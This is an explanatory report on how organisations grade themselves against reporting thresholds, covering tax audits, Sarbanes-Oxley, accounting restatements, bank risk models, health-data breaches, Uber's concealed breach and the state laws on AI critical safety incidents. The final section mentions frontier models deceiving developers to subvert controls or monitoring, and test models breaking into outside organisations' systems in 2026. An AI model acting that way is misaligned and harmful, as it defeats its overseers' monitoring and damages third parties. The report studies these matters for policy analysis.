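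Companies may not have noticed the $10 million threshold at first. A corporation didn't have to do anything to come under the large-business division, so its managers might not have known the division existed. The IRS published audit rates by company size each year, with one group starting at $10 million, but managers had to look them up. The extra schedule that began in 2004 was much harder to overlook because its title included the $10 million figure.

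Companies might also have wanted to avoid the schedule. To check this, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose profits are taxed as their shareholders' income. These companies had to file the schedule from 2006, but the IRS seldom audited them on either side of the threshold. They did not bunch significantly in 2006–07. C corporations stopped bunching in 2009–10, although they still had to file the schedule. Both results suggest that companies bunched more to avoid audits than to avoid paperwork.

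The result for S corporations is less decisive than for C corporations. The 2006–07 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of about $0.26 million, half the C corporations' response. S corporations also bunched significantly in 2008–09, when their audit gap was only 1.4 points. Perhaps the schedule drew companies' attention to the threshold, while audits gave them the reason to stay below it. That would explain why an audit gap of 7.5 points had no visible effect before the schedule existed.

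Another explanation is that assets are hard to adjust. Understating them does not directly reduce a company's tax, and it can make the company look less creditworthy to lenders who read its return. Yet the companies near the line reduced their assets by 5 percent only two years later, so adjusting them cannot have been prohibitively hard. The difficulty may still have deterred companies when the benefit of staying below the line was smaller. DeBacker and colleagues put the cost of an audit at about $6,700 in staff time and $50,000 in extra tax. On those figures, staying below the line saved a company an expected $4,250 when the audit gap was 7.5 points and about $7,800 when it was 13.7. If adjusting cost a typical company $6,000, it would have ignored the line in 2003 and responded to it in 2004.

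Complicated rules may have prevented bunching in Germany. In 2010, the country audited 21.1 percent of firms in its largest size class and 6.9 percent in the class below, but the returns of about 2.7 million firms show no bunching at the line between those classes or at the lower lines. To stay in a lower class, a firm had to keep both its profit and its revenue below separate limits. The limits differed between industries and changed every three years, and firms could not know which year's return would determine their class. The Spanish line, by contrast, was a single revenue figure that stayed the same for over a decade.

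Some taxpayers accept the duties that come with crossing a threshold before they have to. On average, 43 percent of the British companies below the VAT threshold had registered anyway. Some may have registered when their sales were higher, but almost half of those registered and below the threshold in 2004/05 were still both three years later. Liu and colleagues explain that a registered company can reclaim the VAT on its supplies, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. Registration was more common among companies with high supply costs and business customers. The same threshold can lead other companies to stay below it. Among companies with little reason to register, the published bunching estimate rose from about 0.5 in the industries that sold least to consumers to about 1.4 in those that sold most.

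### When bunching is large

Taxpayers can only aim for the favourable side of a threshold if they know where it is. Italy told small firms and self-employed people the revenue above which they were less likely to be audited, so the favourable side was above the threshold. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) used more than 26 million filings and found bunching on the low-risk side. Its model implies that declared revenues were 6.3 to 7.7 percent higher on average than they would have been if the thresholds had been secret. Disclosing a threshold therefore encourages bunching, but it can also make reports more accurate if the authority rewards higher figures.

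Bunching is also easier when the taxpayer controls the figure. A Delhi trader could move an invoice from March to April, while a German firm had to manage profit and revenue together. Sometimes a firm only has to reclassify its income. Dashtimanesh and Vesal (2026) studied firms that earned a tax cut if their reported income grew fast enough. The firms reached the required growth mainly by claiming fewer exemptions and declaring more of their income as taxable. An AI developer has similar control when it decides whether an event fits the description of a reportable incident.

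Weak outside records make a false figure safer to report, but the Spanish results show that good records don't prevent bunching if few people check them below the threshold. In that case, good records can even give taxpayers a stronger reason to stay below it.

Finally, crossing the line has to impose a large new burden. Marx found that 2.6 percent of charities approaching the line for the first time bunched below it, compared with only 0.5 percent of those that had been above it the year before. He attributes part of the difference to the one-time work of learning the form and setting up the records it requires. By the same reasoning, a developer that has already built stronger safeguards for one model would gain less by grading the next model low.

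## Do listed companies and banks grade themselves leniently?

Some listed companies and banks do grade themselves leniently, and the clearest evidence concerns those for which an honest grade would be unusually costly. A listed company decides whether an error in its old accounts was serious, and a large bank estimates the risk of its own trades and loans. Both tasks require more judgement than reporting sales on a tax return, so they are more like an AI developer's grading of itself. Listed companies also face a numerical line, so researchers can count the cases on each side of it.

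### A line at 75 million dollars

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. It also requires an outside auditor to vouch for those controls, which is probably the act's most expensive demand on a small company. Companies with a public float below $75 million have never had to meet the auditor requirement. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by managers, directors or very large shareholders.

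Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected 160,988 public floats from the annual reports of 23,719 companies and other filers between 1993 and 2015. About 20,000 of the floats were close enough to the $75 million threshold to use. He found no detectable bunching before the act. From 2003, filers reported 1,272 floats between $66 million and $75 million, compared with the 1,121 predicted by the fitted curve. The excess of 151 implies companies lowered their floats by up to $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent of the threshold, which is about the same share as for the Spanish firms avoiding the Large Taxpayers' Unit.

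Nearly all of the excess (146 of the 151) came from 2003 to 2009. Compliance may have become cheaper later, as accountants and lawyers got used to the rules. Companies may also have worried at first that the rules above the line would get stricter, and a company that crossed the line could not easily go back. The data don't show which explanation is right.

The size of the response is less certain than its existence. In *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, an earlier version of the study, Dharmapala (2016) put the excess at 257 reports and the shift at $1.7 million. The later version found 151 extra reports below the line but only 56 missing above it to account for them. When he used the pre-2003 distribution as a guide to the expected counts, both numbers came to about 107 and the shift fell to roughly $0.8 million.

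Dharmapala could not identify the individual companies that had bunched. But only companies that had not yet crossed the $75 million line had a reason to stay just under it, because a company that had crossed remained subject to the extra duties until its float fell below $50 million. The 2016 version also found that companies that repeatedly reported floats in the bunching range had more debt and invested less. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) reported that avoidance was more likely at companies with powerful chief executives.

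A company measures its float on a single day, the last business day of its second quarter, so it can benefit from even a brief dip in its share price. Nondorf and colleagues found that companies near the line temporarily lost market value in the measurement quarter, while comparable companies gained. Some of those near the line had reported lower earnings, which would have dampened investors' expectations. Dharmapala summarises other accounting research, which found that companies below the line also cut investment, paid out more cash and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.

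Most of these responses change what companies actually do, although some are wasteful. Gao (2016), whose work Dharmapala also describes, found one that changed only the classification. He used ownership records to estimate what 716 companies' floats should have been. Companies that probably faced higher compliance costs counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the float without any change in ownership. The rules define an insider partly by whether the person controls the company, and companies differ on whether a 5 or a 10 percent holding is enough for control.

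Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, had noticed that companies bunched below the line in a sample of 301. Because companies could have chosen their side of the line, he used their floats from 2002, before they had any reason to adjust them. He found that complying with Section 404 reduced the market value of small companies. That gave managers a motive to stay below the line, but it could also cause bunching without any manipulation. If investors mark a company's shares down by 4 percent because they expect it to cross, a float that would have been $77 million ends up at about $74 million, even if the managers were happy to comply.

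Some companies chose to have the auditor's check. Until 2007, companies above the line could also use a simpler form to sell new shares, so a few had a reason to be above it.

The 2016 study found more companies bunched between $69 million and $71 million than right at the threshold. Dharmapala suggests that some left themselves a margin because they can't control their share price on the measurement day. An AI developer with a noisy test might do the same, and its scores would then not cluster directly below the threshold.

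### Deciding that an error is immaterial

When a company finds an error in its past accounts, it must decide whether the error is material. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, counts an error as material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. The Board sets no numerical threshold, though accountants often start from 5 percent of income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has warned that smaller errors can also be material, for example if they turned a loss into a profit or allowed the company to meet analysts' forecasts. Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million, but the true figure was $97 million. The error is only about 3 percent, but if analysts had forecast $98 million, it hid that the company had missed the forecast.

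If the error is material, the company must restate its accounts. It corrects the old statements and files a public notice that investors should no longer rely on them, and its auditor revises the original opinion. If the error is immaterial, the company can make a revision instead, which only requires correcting the old figures in a later report, typically with a footnote. In the 2000s and 2010s, many companies' clawback rules let them recover executives' bonuses after a restatement but generally not after a revision.

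In *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (Thompson, 2023), 29 percent of revisions met at least one common test of materiality. Managers who faced a clawback were 15 to 29 percent more likely to report one of these suspect revisions. The effect was especially clear when the company could recover bonuses without proving misconduct, and when the correction sharply reduced past profits.

The share of suspect revisions depends heavily on which tests are counted. *Revisions Versus Restatements* (Thompson, 2017), an earlier dissertation on 2,476 corrections, put the share at 38 percent. Only 6 percent of revisions changed annual income by more than both 5 percent of pre-tax income and 1 percent of revenue. Far more met a test based on the nature of the error, since 24 percent affected a core revenue or expense account and 11 percent changed whether the company had met analysts' forecasts. A manager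 could honestly consider many of these errors unimportant. Fifteen percent of full restatements met none of the tests, so those companies had apparently graded their errors more severely than the tests required.

Managers may know things about an error that outsiders can't see in the accounts. Thompson accepts this but argues that it would not explain why revisions follow managers' incentives. The argument is reasonable, but companies with clawbacks may differ from other companies in other ways. Thompson's summary of a draft, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), reports that companies with clawbacks used revisions for 70.1 percent of their material errors, compared with 26.8 percent for other companies. The published effect is much smaller, so other differences between the companies probably explain part of the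 gap.

Earlier research had found little sign that companies classified errors strategically. According to Thompson, Tan and Young (2015) found that companies making revisions tended to be more profitable and better governed than those making restatements, and concluded that the former were acting in good faith. Thompson replies that such studies mixed borderline errors with many plainly trivial ones, where managers had nothing to hide. Thompson also found that auditors who specialised in a company's industry made strategic classification less common, but that using one of the four largest audit firms made no difference.

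Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, found that errors companies call immaterial predict later errors, both material and immaterial, as well as weaknesses in internal controls and critical letters from the SEC. This doesn't show that the companies misgraded the errors, because careless bookkeeping would produce small errors first and large ones later. The data company Audit Analytics, summarizing an earlier version of the paper in its *Literature Review*, reports that immaterial errors roughly doubled in frequency between 2008 and 2014 while material ones halved. The two kinds overlapped in size, as one would expect if companies considered more than size when classifying them.

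Better accounting could explain why serious errors became rarer, but Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality* reports an SEC staff observation that some companies' analyses seemed biased toward the milder grade. The Center for Audit Quality examined 5,793 corrections from 2013 to 2022 and found that full restatements fell from 28 to 18 percent of the total over the first seven years, then rose to 38 percent in 2022.

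All of these studies depend on companies correcting their errors in public. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) instead examines companies that appeared to have backdated stock options. Backdating means recording an option as if the company had granted it on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which makes it more valuable to the executive. Nearly nine in ten companies that seemed to have done this on a material scale never restated their accounts. Those that did were more likely to have a finance chief who had not been involved in the backdating. Some of the outside estimates of materiality could be wrong, but that would not easily explain why restatements were more likely under uninvolved finance chiefs.

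### Banks that measure their own trading risk

Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. For a bank's trading business, international rules tie the amount to value-at-risk (VaR), a risk estimate from the bank's own model, so a lower VaR means a lower capital requirement. VaR is usually the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100.

Regulators check the estimate by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its reported VaR. Suppose a bank's daily profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. Its true VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $23.3 million. If it reports $18.6 million, it will have an exception on about 3 percent of days, or roughly two in a quarter of 63 trading days. If it reported its true VaR, it would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

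capital requirement = multiplier × VaR × √10

The √10 converts a one-day risk to ten days, and the multiplier is normally 3. The honest bank needs $221 million in capital and the dishonest one needs $176 million. If exceptions reach ten in a year, the multiplier rises to 4 and the dishonest bank needs $235 million, more than the honest bank. But the saving comes before the penalty, so a bank that is short of capital may accept the penalty if it expects to be able to raise money more cheaply by then.

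Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested this in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, using data from 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly fewer than accurate models should produce. The average was only 0.09 in the calm years before 2007 and 0.15 after 2009, which suggests that the banks often overstated their risk in those periods. It rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis.

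Volatile markets would have increased exceptions at every bank, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. A riskier portfolio doesn't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have an exception on one day in 100.

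Poor modelling could explain this, since a bank unprepared for the crisis might have both lost capital and misjudged its risks. Begley and colleagues used a regulatory line to separate poor modelling from strategy. A bank with no more than four exceptions in the past year is in a "green" zone, and a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth exception, but less reason to avoid a sixth. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and their exceptions rose more steeply as their capital fell.

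The researchers assume that model quality does not change sharply between four exceptions and five. A bank with more past exceptions probably has a somewhat worse model, but the model would have to be much worse to produce a fivefold difference. If their reading is right, banks just below the line were more careful because understating risk would have pushed them across it.

Banks have several lawful ways to make a risk model more lenient. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that reported value-at-risk followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of equity.

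### Several banks, one loan

A large company often borrows from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the same loan. Under the Basel II rules, a bank can calculate how much capital the loan requires using its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. American regulators collect these estimates from the largest banks, so their data show how several banks graded the same borrower at the same time. The table gives invented estimates for three loans.

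| Loan | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Median | Bank A minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | −0.3 |
| Airline | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| Water company | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | −0.1 |

The airline is far riskier than the water company, but all three banks graded both, so subtracting each borrower's median estimate removes most of that difference. What remains is each bank's tendency to estimate high or low, plus noise. One low estimate from Bank A means little, since it may know the supermarket's managers well. If its estimates are usually below the median across hundreds of loans, it is more lenient than the others. This method doesn't require waiting for defaults or estimating how many loans would have been near a threshold, so it works without a histogram. It is the same comparison with outside graders suggested earlier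 for AI models, except that here every grader has a stake in the answer.

*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates of the chance of default on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The most lenient bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and the most severe bank's were 69 percent above it. More banks leaned high than low. Banks with less capital relative to their risks reported lower estimates, by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. That is a tenth of the typical loan's estimate of 0.7 percent. In one of the paper's examples, cutting an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent reduces the capital the bank needs for the loan by about a sixth.

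Plosser and Santos found that the same bank reported lower risk when its capital was lower. A less cautious temperament would not explain this, because it should not make a bank's estimates change much as its capital changes. Poor skill would make estimates inaccurate without consistently lowering them. Losses on past loans would not produce the pattern either, because a bank that had just learned its borrowers were risky should raise its estimates.

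Selection is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a bank joins a syndicate partly because it thinks the loan is safe. The loans it holds will therefore tend to be ones it views more favourably than others do. More selective banks did report lower risk, but the link between capital and reported risk remained after the researchers accounted for how many loans each bank joined. It also appeared among banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have less freedom to choose.

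Banks with better private information would also have good reason to disagree with the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement within syndicates to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. Plosser and Santos used the interest rates that banks charged to test for better information. If low-capital banks knew more about their borrowers, their risk estimates should have explained their interest rates at least as well as other banks' estimates did. Their estimates explained the rates less well, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of the estimates. The tendency toward low estimates was also stronger on large and risky loans, where it saved the most capital, and weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, for which more hard information is available.

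These results make strategy the more likely explanation for the link with capital, but not for most of the disagreement between banks. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks differed widely in their estimates for loans they shared, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Some of the banks that Plosser and Santos studied had less to gain from a low estimate because they were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, although they could expect their models to matter later.

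Comparing graders with each other can reveal only relative leniency. If every bank in a syndicate halved its estimates, none would stand out. Behn and colleagues (2014), as Plosser and Santos describe, checked German banks' estimates against actual defaults. They compared loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own model with loans under a standard formula, where a low estimate did not reduce the requirement. The banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under their own models, yet those loans were more likely to default.

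## Do organisations understate data breaches to avoid notification?

Some organisations certainly do, but nobody outside government can tell how common it is. Researchers could check German banks' risk estimates against later defaults, but the number of patients in a stolen database is much harder to check, because often only the organisation that lost the data can count them. The best-known American threshold for breaches is 500 people, and the government publishes individual records only for breaches that affect 500 or more. Securities law and European data-protection law define their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so the evidence there comes mainly from individual cases.

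### What changes at 500 people

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects Americans' medical records. A hospital or insurer must tell patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, however few they are. Its other duties depend on how many people are affected, according to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The organisation must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to HHS within 60 days, but can report smaller breaches once a year. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, it must also notify the local media.

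HHS posts every breach affecting 500 or more people on a public website, known in the industry as the "Wall of Shame". Its Office for Civil Rights investigates all of these breaches, but its reports to Congress show that it almost never investigates smaller ones. The 2024 figures are from the office's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, and the 2023 figures are from the previous year's report.

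| | 500 or more people | Fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in 2023 | 732 | 68,315 |
| Investigations opened | 732 | 9 |
| Breaches in 2024 | 663 | 74,299 |
| Investigations opened | 663 | 2 |

In 2024, a hospital that reported 499 affected patients instead of 500 would have reduced its chance of an investigation from certainty to about 1 in 37,000 if the Office for Civil Rights chose its small cases at random, which it probably doesn't. In 2016 the office announced that it would investigate more small breaches, and National Law Review's *Smaller HIPAA Breaches To Get More Attention by Office for Civil Rights* (2016) listed the size of the breach among the factors it would consider. The office had by then reached a $50,000 settlement over a breach that affected 441 people. But the figures for 2023 and 2024 show little sign that it is investigating more small breaches.

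An investigation is also likely to find a violation. HHS Office of Inspector General's *OCR Should Strengthen Its Followup of Breaches of Patient Health Information* (2015) examined a sample of large breaches from 2009 to 2011. In 93 percent of the closed cases, the Office for Civil Rights had found that the organisation broke at least one HIPAA standard. Fines are rare, though. Of the 785 breach investigations that the office completed in 2024, 12 ended in a payment, totalling $7.8 million, or about $10,000 per completed investigation. For an organisation that crosses the notification threshold, bad publicity, possible lawsuits, and the work of answering investigators and fixing what they find are probably larger burdens than fines.

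An organisation can avoid these costs by counting fewer patients, or by deciding that no breach occurred. HIPAA limits the second option by presuming that any improper use or disclosure of patient records is a breach. To avoid notifying anyone, the organisation must normally show a low probability that the information was compromised, taking into account what the data contained, who received it, whether that person viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. It must also keep the documents that support its decision. The default is therefore the stricter grade, as in METR's template for AI developers, but the organisation still grades its own incident.

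### The missing side of the histogram

Evasion at this line would produce an unusually large number of breaches reported as affecting just under 500 people. HHS does not publish individual breaches of that size, and in 2015 ProPublica's *Small-Scale Violations of Medical Privacy Often Cause the Most Harm* reported that the department had rejected freedom-of-information requests for them. Researchers who rely on the public list have to leave out small breaches, as *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* did.

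The published totals do set a limit on how big the pile could be. The small breaches of 2024 affected 340,618 people, or 4.6 each on average. Most were mishaps such as a letter or test result sent to the wrong patient. Let n be the number that affected between 450 and 499 people. Each of those accounts for at least 450 people, and every other report presumably accounts for at least one, so

450n + (74,299 − n) ≤ 340,618

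which means that n is at most 593. That is less than 1 percent of the small breaches, but it is nearly as many as all the large breaches that year. The totals therefore can't rule out a substantial pile below the line.

The Inspector General's office obtained the unpublished records. It drew a random sample of 150 small breaches from the 30,284 that organisations reported between September 2009 and March 2011, and found that the Office for Civil Rights had not investigated any of them or entered them in its case-tracking system. But the review covered how the Office for Civil Rights followed up on breaches, not whether the reported numbers of people affected clustered just below 500.

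State records have similar gaps. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) compares breach reports across states, but its Washington data cover only breaches that affected more than 500 residents. No published study appears to have used HHS's small-breach records or a state threshold to test for bunching.

Another approach is to start from an independent list of attacks. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* matched a database of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, against the HHS list. This can identify attacks missing from the HHS list. However, an attack could be missing because it affected fewer than 500 people, because it exposed no patient data, or because the hospital failed to report it. Only the last would be a violation, and the comparison would not catch a hospital that reported 499 people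 affected when the true number was 520.

### Why so many breaches affect exactly 500 or 501 people

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' public list of breaches has an unusual cluster just above the 500-person threshold for listing, rather than below it. Of the 100 entries for 22 June to 28 August 2026, 25 list fewer than 1,000 people affected.

| People affected | Entries |
|---|---|
| 500 or 501 | 13 |
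| 502–599 | 2 |
| 600–699 | 4 |
| 700–799 | 3 |
| 800–899 | 2 |
| 900–999 | 1 |

The 12 entries from 502 to 999 are spread across 498 possible values. At that rate, 500 and 501 together would have about 0.05 entries, but they have 13. Rounding can't be the main reason for the excess, because seven of the 13 entries are 501, which is not a round number, and no entry is exactly 600, 700, 800, 900 or 1,000.

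These figures are mostly placeholders. All 13 entries concern hacking, where it can take months to work out whose records the intruder accessed. HHS tells organisations that don't yet know the number to file an estimate and correct it later. Many enter 500 or 501, which The HIPAA Journal describes as common when the count is unknown. Clustering at particular values because of how people report a number is called heaping.

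An organisation trying to evade the rule would have no reason to choose these numbers, because entering 500 brings a public listing and an investigation that entering 499 could have avoided or at least delayed. If the organisation doesn't know whether the breach reaches the threshold, entering 500 is a precautionary classification. Often, though, it probably knows that the true number is well above 500 and enters the smallest figure that satisfies the rule, which shows no particular caution.

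The most extreme example is Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor hit by a ransomware attack in February 2024. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* records that the company reported 500 affected people in July 2024. It had sent about 100 million notices by October, and in July 2025 it raised its count to 192.7 million people. HHS had opened an investigation before the company filed its first report, so the low initial figure did not prevent one.

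Change Healthcare corrected its figure, but many organisations don't. In *ENFORCEMENT: How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected*, the news site DataBreaches.net counted 57 reports from 2023 that used 500 as a placeholder. Only four of the organisations had updated them by the end of the year. Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, found that 38 of the 57, or two-thirds, were still unchanged in September 2024. The HIPAA Journal says organisations usually update these figures. That may be true over a longer period, but Vanwyk also found 36 entries of exactly 500 from 2019 to 2022, a few of which may be accurate.

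An organisation that never updates its placeholder figure has passed the reporting threshold but may still be understating the breach. DataBreaches.net found that some had apparently given newer numbers to Maine's attorney general without updating HHS, so those organisations knew that the federal figure was out of date. The site also read HHS's closing statements on early breaches listed at 500 and found none that questioned the number. Unless someone checks the number, nobody can be sure that the organisation identified and notified every patient.

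Old placeholders also distort the statistics. DataBreaches.net multiplied the average size of a breach by 53 and estimated that the 2023 list omitted almost ten million people. That estimate is probably too high, because a few enormous breaches raise the average far above the typical breach. If HHS released its small-breach records, a researcher testing for bunching would first have to set aside the entries at 500 and 501, because the spike there could hide a smaller one at 499.

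### When is a cyberattack material?

American securities law relies on a judgement of materiality rather than a fixed number like the 500-person line. Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The test for materiality is essentially the same as for accounting errors. The SEC tells companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but a company that decides slowly still gains time because the deadline runs from its decision rather than from the attack.

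A company can also announce an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers other events. At first, several companies used Item 1.05 without having decided that their incident was material. UnitedHealth did so in February 2024 after the attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, saying it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack went on to cost UnitedHealth more than $2 billion, so Item 1.05 was the right category.

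In May 2024, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. He suggested reporting incidents that were immaterial or still undecided under another item, such as 8.01. He was concerned that investors would otherwise be unable to tell which incidents mattered. The advice made Item 1.05 filings more informative, but it also discouraged companies from choosing that stricter category as a precaution.

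Companies then used Item 8.01 more often. Comparing filings before and after the statement can't show whether they were grading leniently, because an honest company following the advice would have switched too. Item 8.01 filings are also public, so a company that chose the milder label still disclosed the incident. A better test would track how many Item 8.01 incidents proved costly and how quickly the companies then filed under Item 1.05. Even that would miss companies that decided an incident was immaterial and announced nothing.

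Some companies have understated attacks in their filings. In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast between $990,000 and $4 million each for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the 2020 hack of the software company SolarWinds. According to the SEC, Unisys had described its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. All four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their statements predated Item 1.05, so the cases don't show that the rule caused companies to minimise incidents. In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

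### Risk and high risk in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two thresholds for notification, both defined in words rather than numbers. An organisation must report a breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is likely to be high. In *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023) identify six goals behind these duties.

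Suppose a clinic loses an encrypted laptop and believes the password was strong. If it judges that the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk, it reports nothing, although it must keep an internal record. If it judges that there is a risk but not a high one, it tells the authority but not the patients, and the authority can disagree and order it to tell them. The threshold for telling the authority is lower than the one for telling the people affected, so the authority has a chance to check how organisations apply the higher threshold.

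In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove most of that check. Under its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law, organisations would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. It would spare authorities many trivial reports, but it would also set the same threshold for notifying the authority as for notifying the patients. An organisation that graded a serious breach just below high risk would then avoid having to notify either.

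Before the GDPR took effect, the Netherlands had a higher threshold for notifying the authority of a breach. *130 days 1500 notifications* (2016) reports that the Dutch authority nevertheless received more than 1,500 notifications in about the first four months of the country's 2016 law. Many organisations were evidently willing to judge that their own breaches met a threshold defined in words, but we cannot tell from this figure how many others judged that theirs fell below it.

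### Uber's bug bounty

Uber's response to a 2016 breach is the clearest case of an organisation disguising a reportable event as something milder. Hackers downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the new one.

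Uber ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers who find security flaws and report them responsibly. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through it, ten times the programme's usual maximum. The hackers also signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data. This made a reportable theft look like authorised research, which Uber would not have had to report. Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected. The breach became public only in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) uses it as an example of late reporting.

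In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld the conviction.

Prosecutors had the false agreements, testimony from former colleagues, and an active federal investigation from which Sullivan had concealed the breach. The jury did not convict him of missing a notification deadline or misjudging the breach's severity, and he might well have gone unpunished if he had honestly decided to treat the incident as a bug bounty.

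## Which AI incidents must be reported, and who decided in 2026?

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The developer normally makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies, just as a hospital does with a data breach. In 2026, models being tested at several companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. California's law apparently did not require a report of any of these events, mostly because its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. But in the best-documented case, whether the law required a report was less clear than state officials suggested.

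### The four categories

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
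4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the ways a model might do this, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control.

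The first three categories require actual harm. If criminals stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments will mostly receive reports of disasters they would have heard about anyway. Only the fourth category can cover a warning sign that has injured nobody, and it leaves the most to the developer's judgement.

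Lawmakers chose this line after considering stricter rules. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that narrowed several definitions and added exemptions, including one for risks from information that a model repeats in much the same form as a public source. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though as the author of both bills he has an interest in saying so.

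### Deadlines, penalties and confidentiality

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES, and 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and allows only 72 hours for a report. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million for any violation.

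A California report need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals, but the totals will cover only reported incidents.

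Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. They must do so every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A summary could alert officials to a problem that has not yet caused a reportable incident, but the developer writes the summary and decides how thorough the assessment will be.

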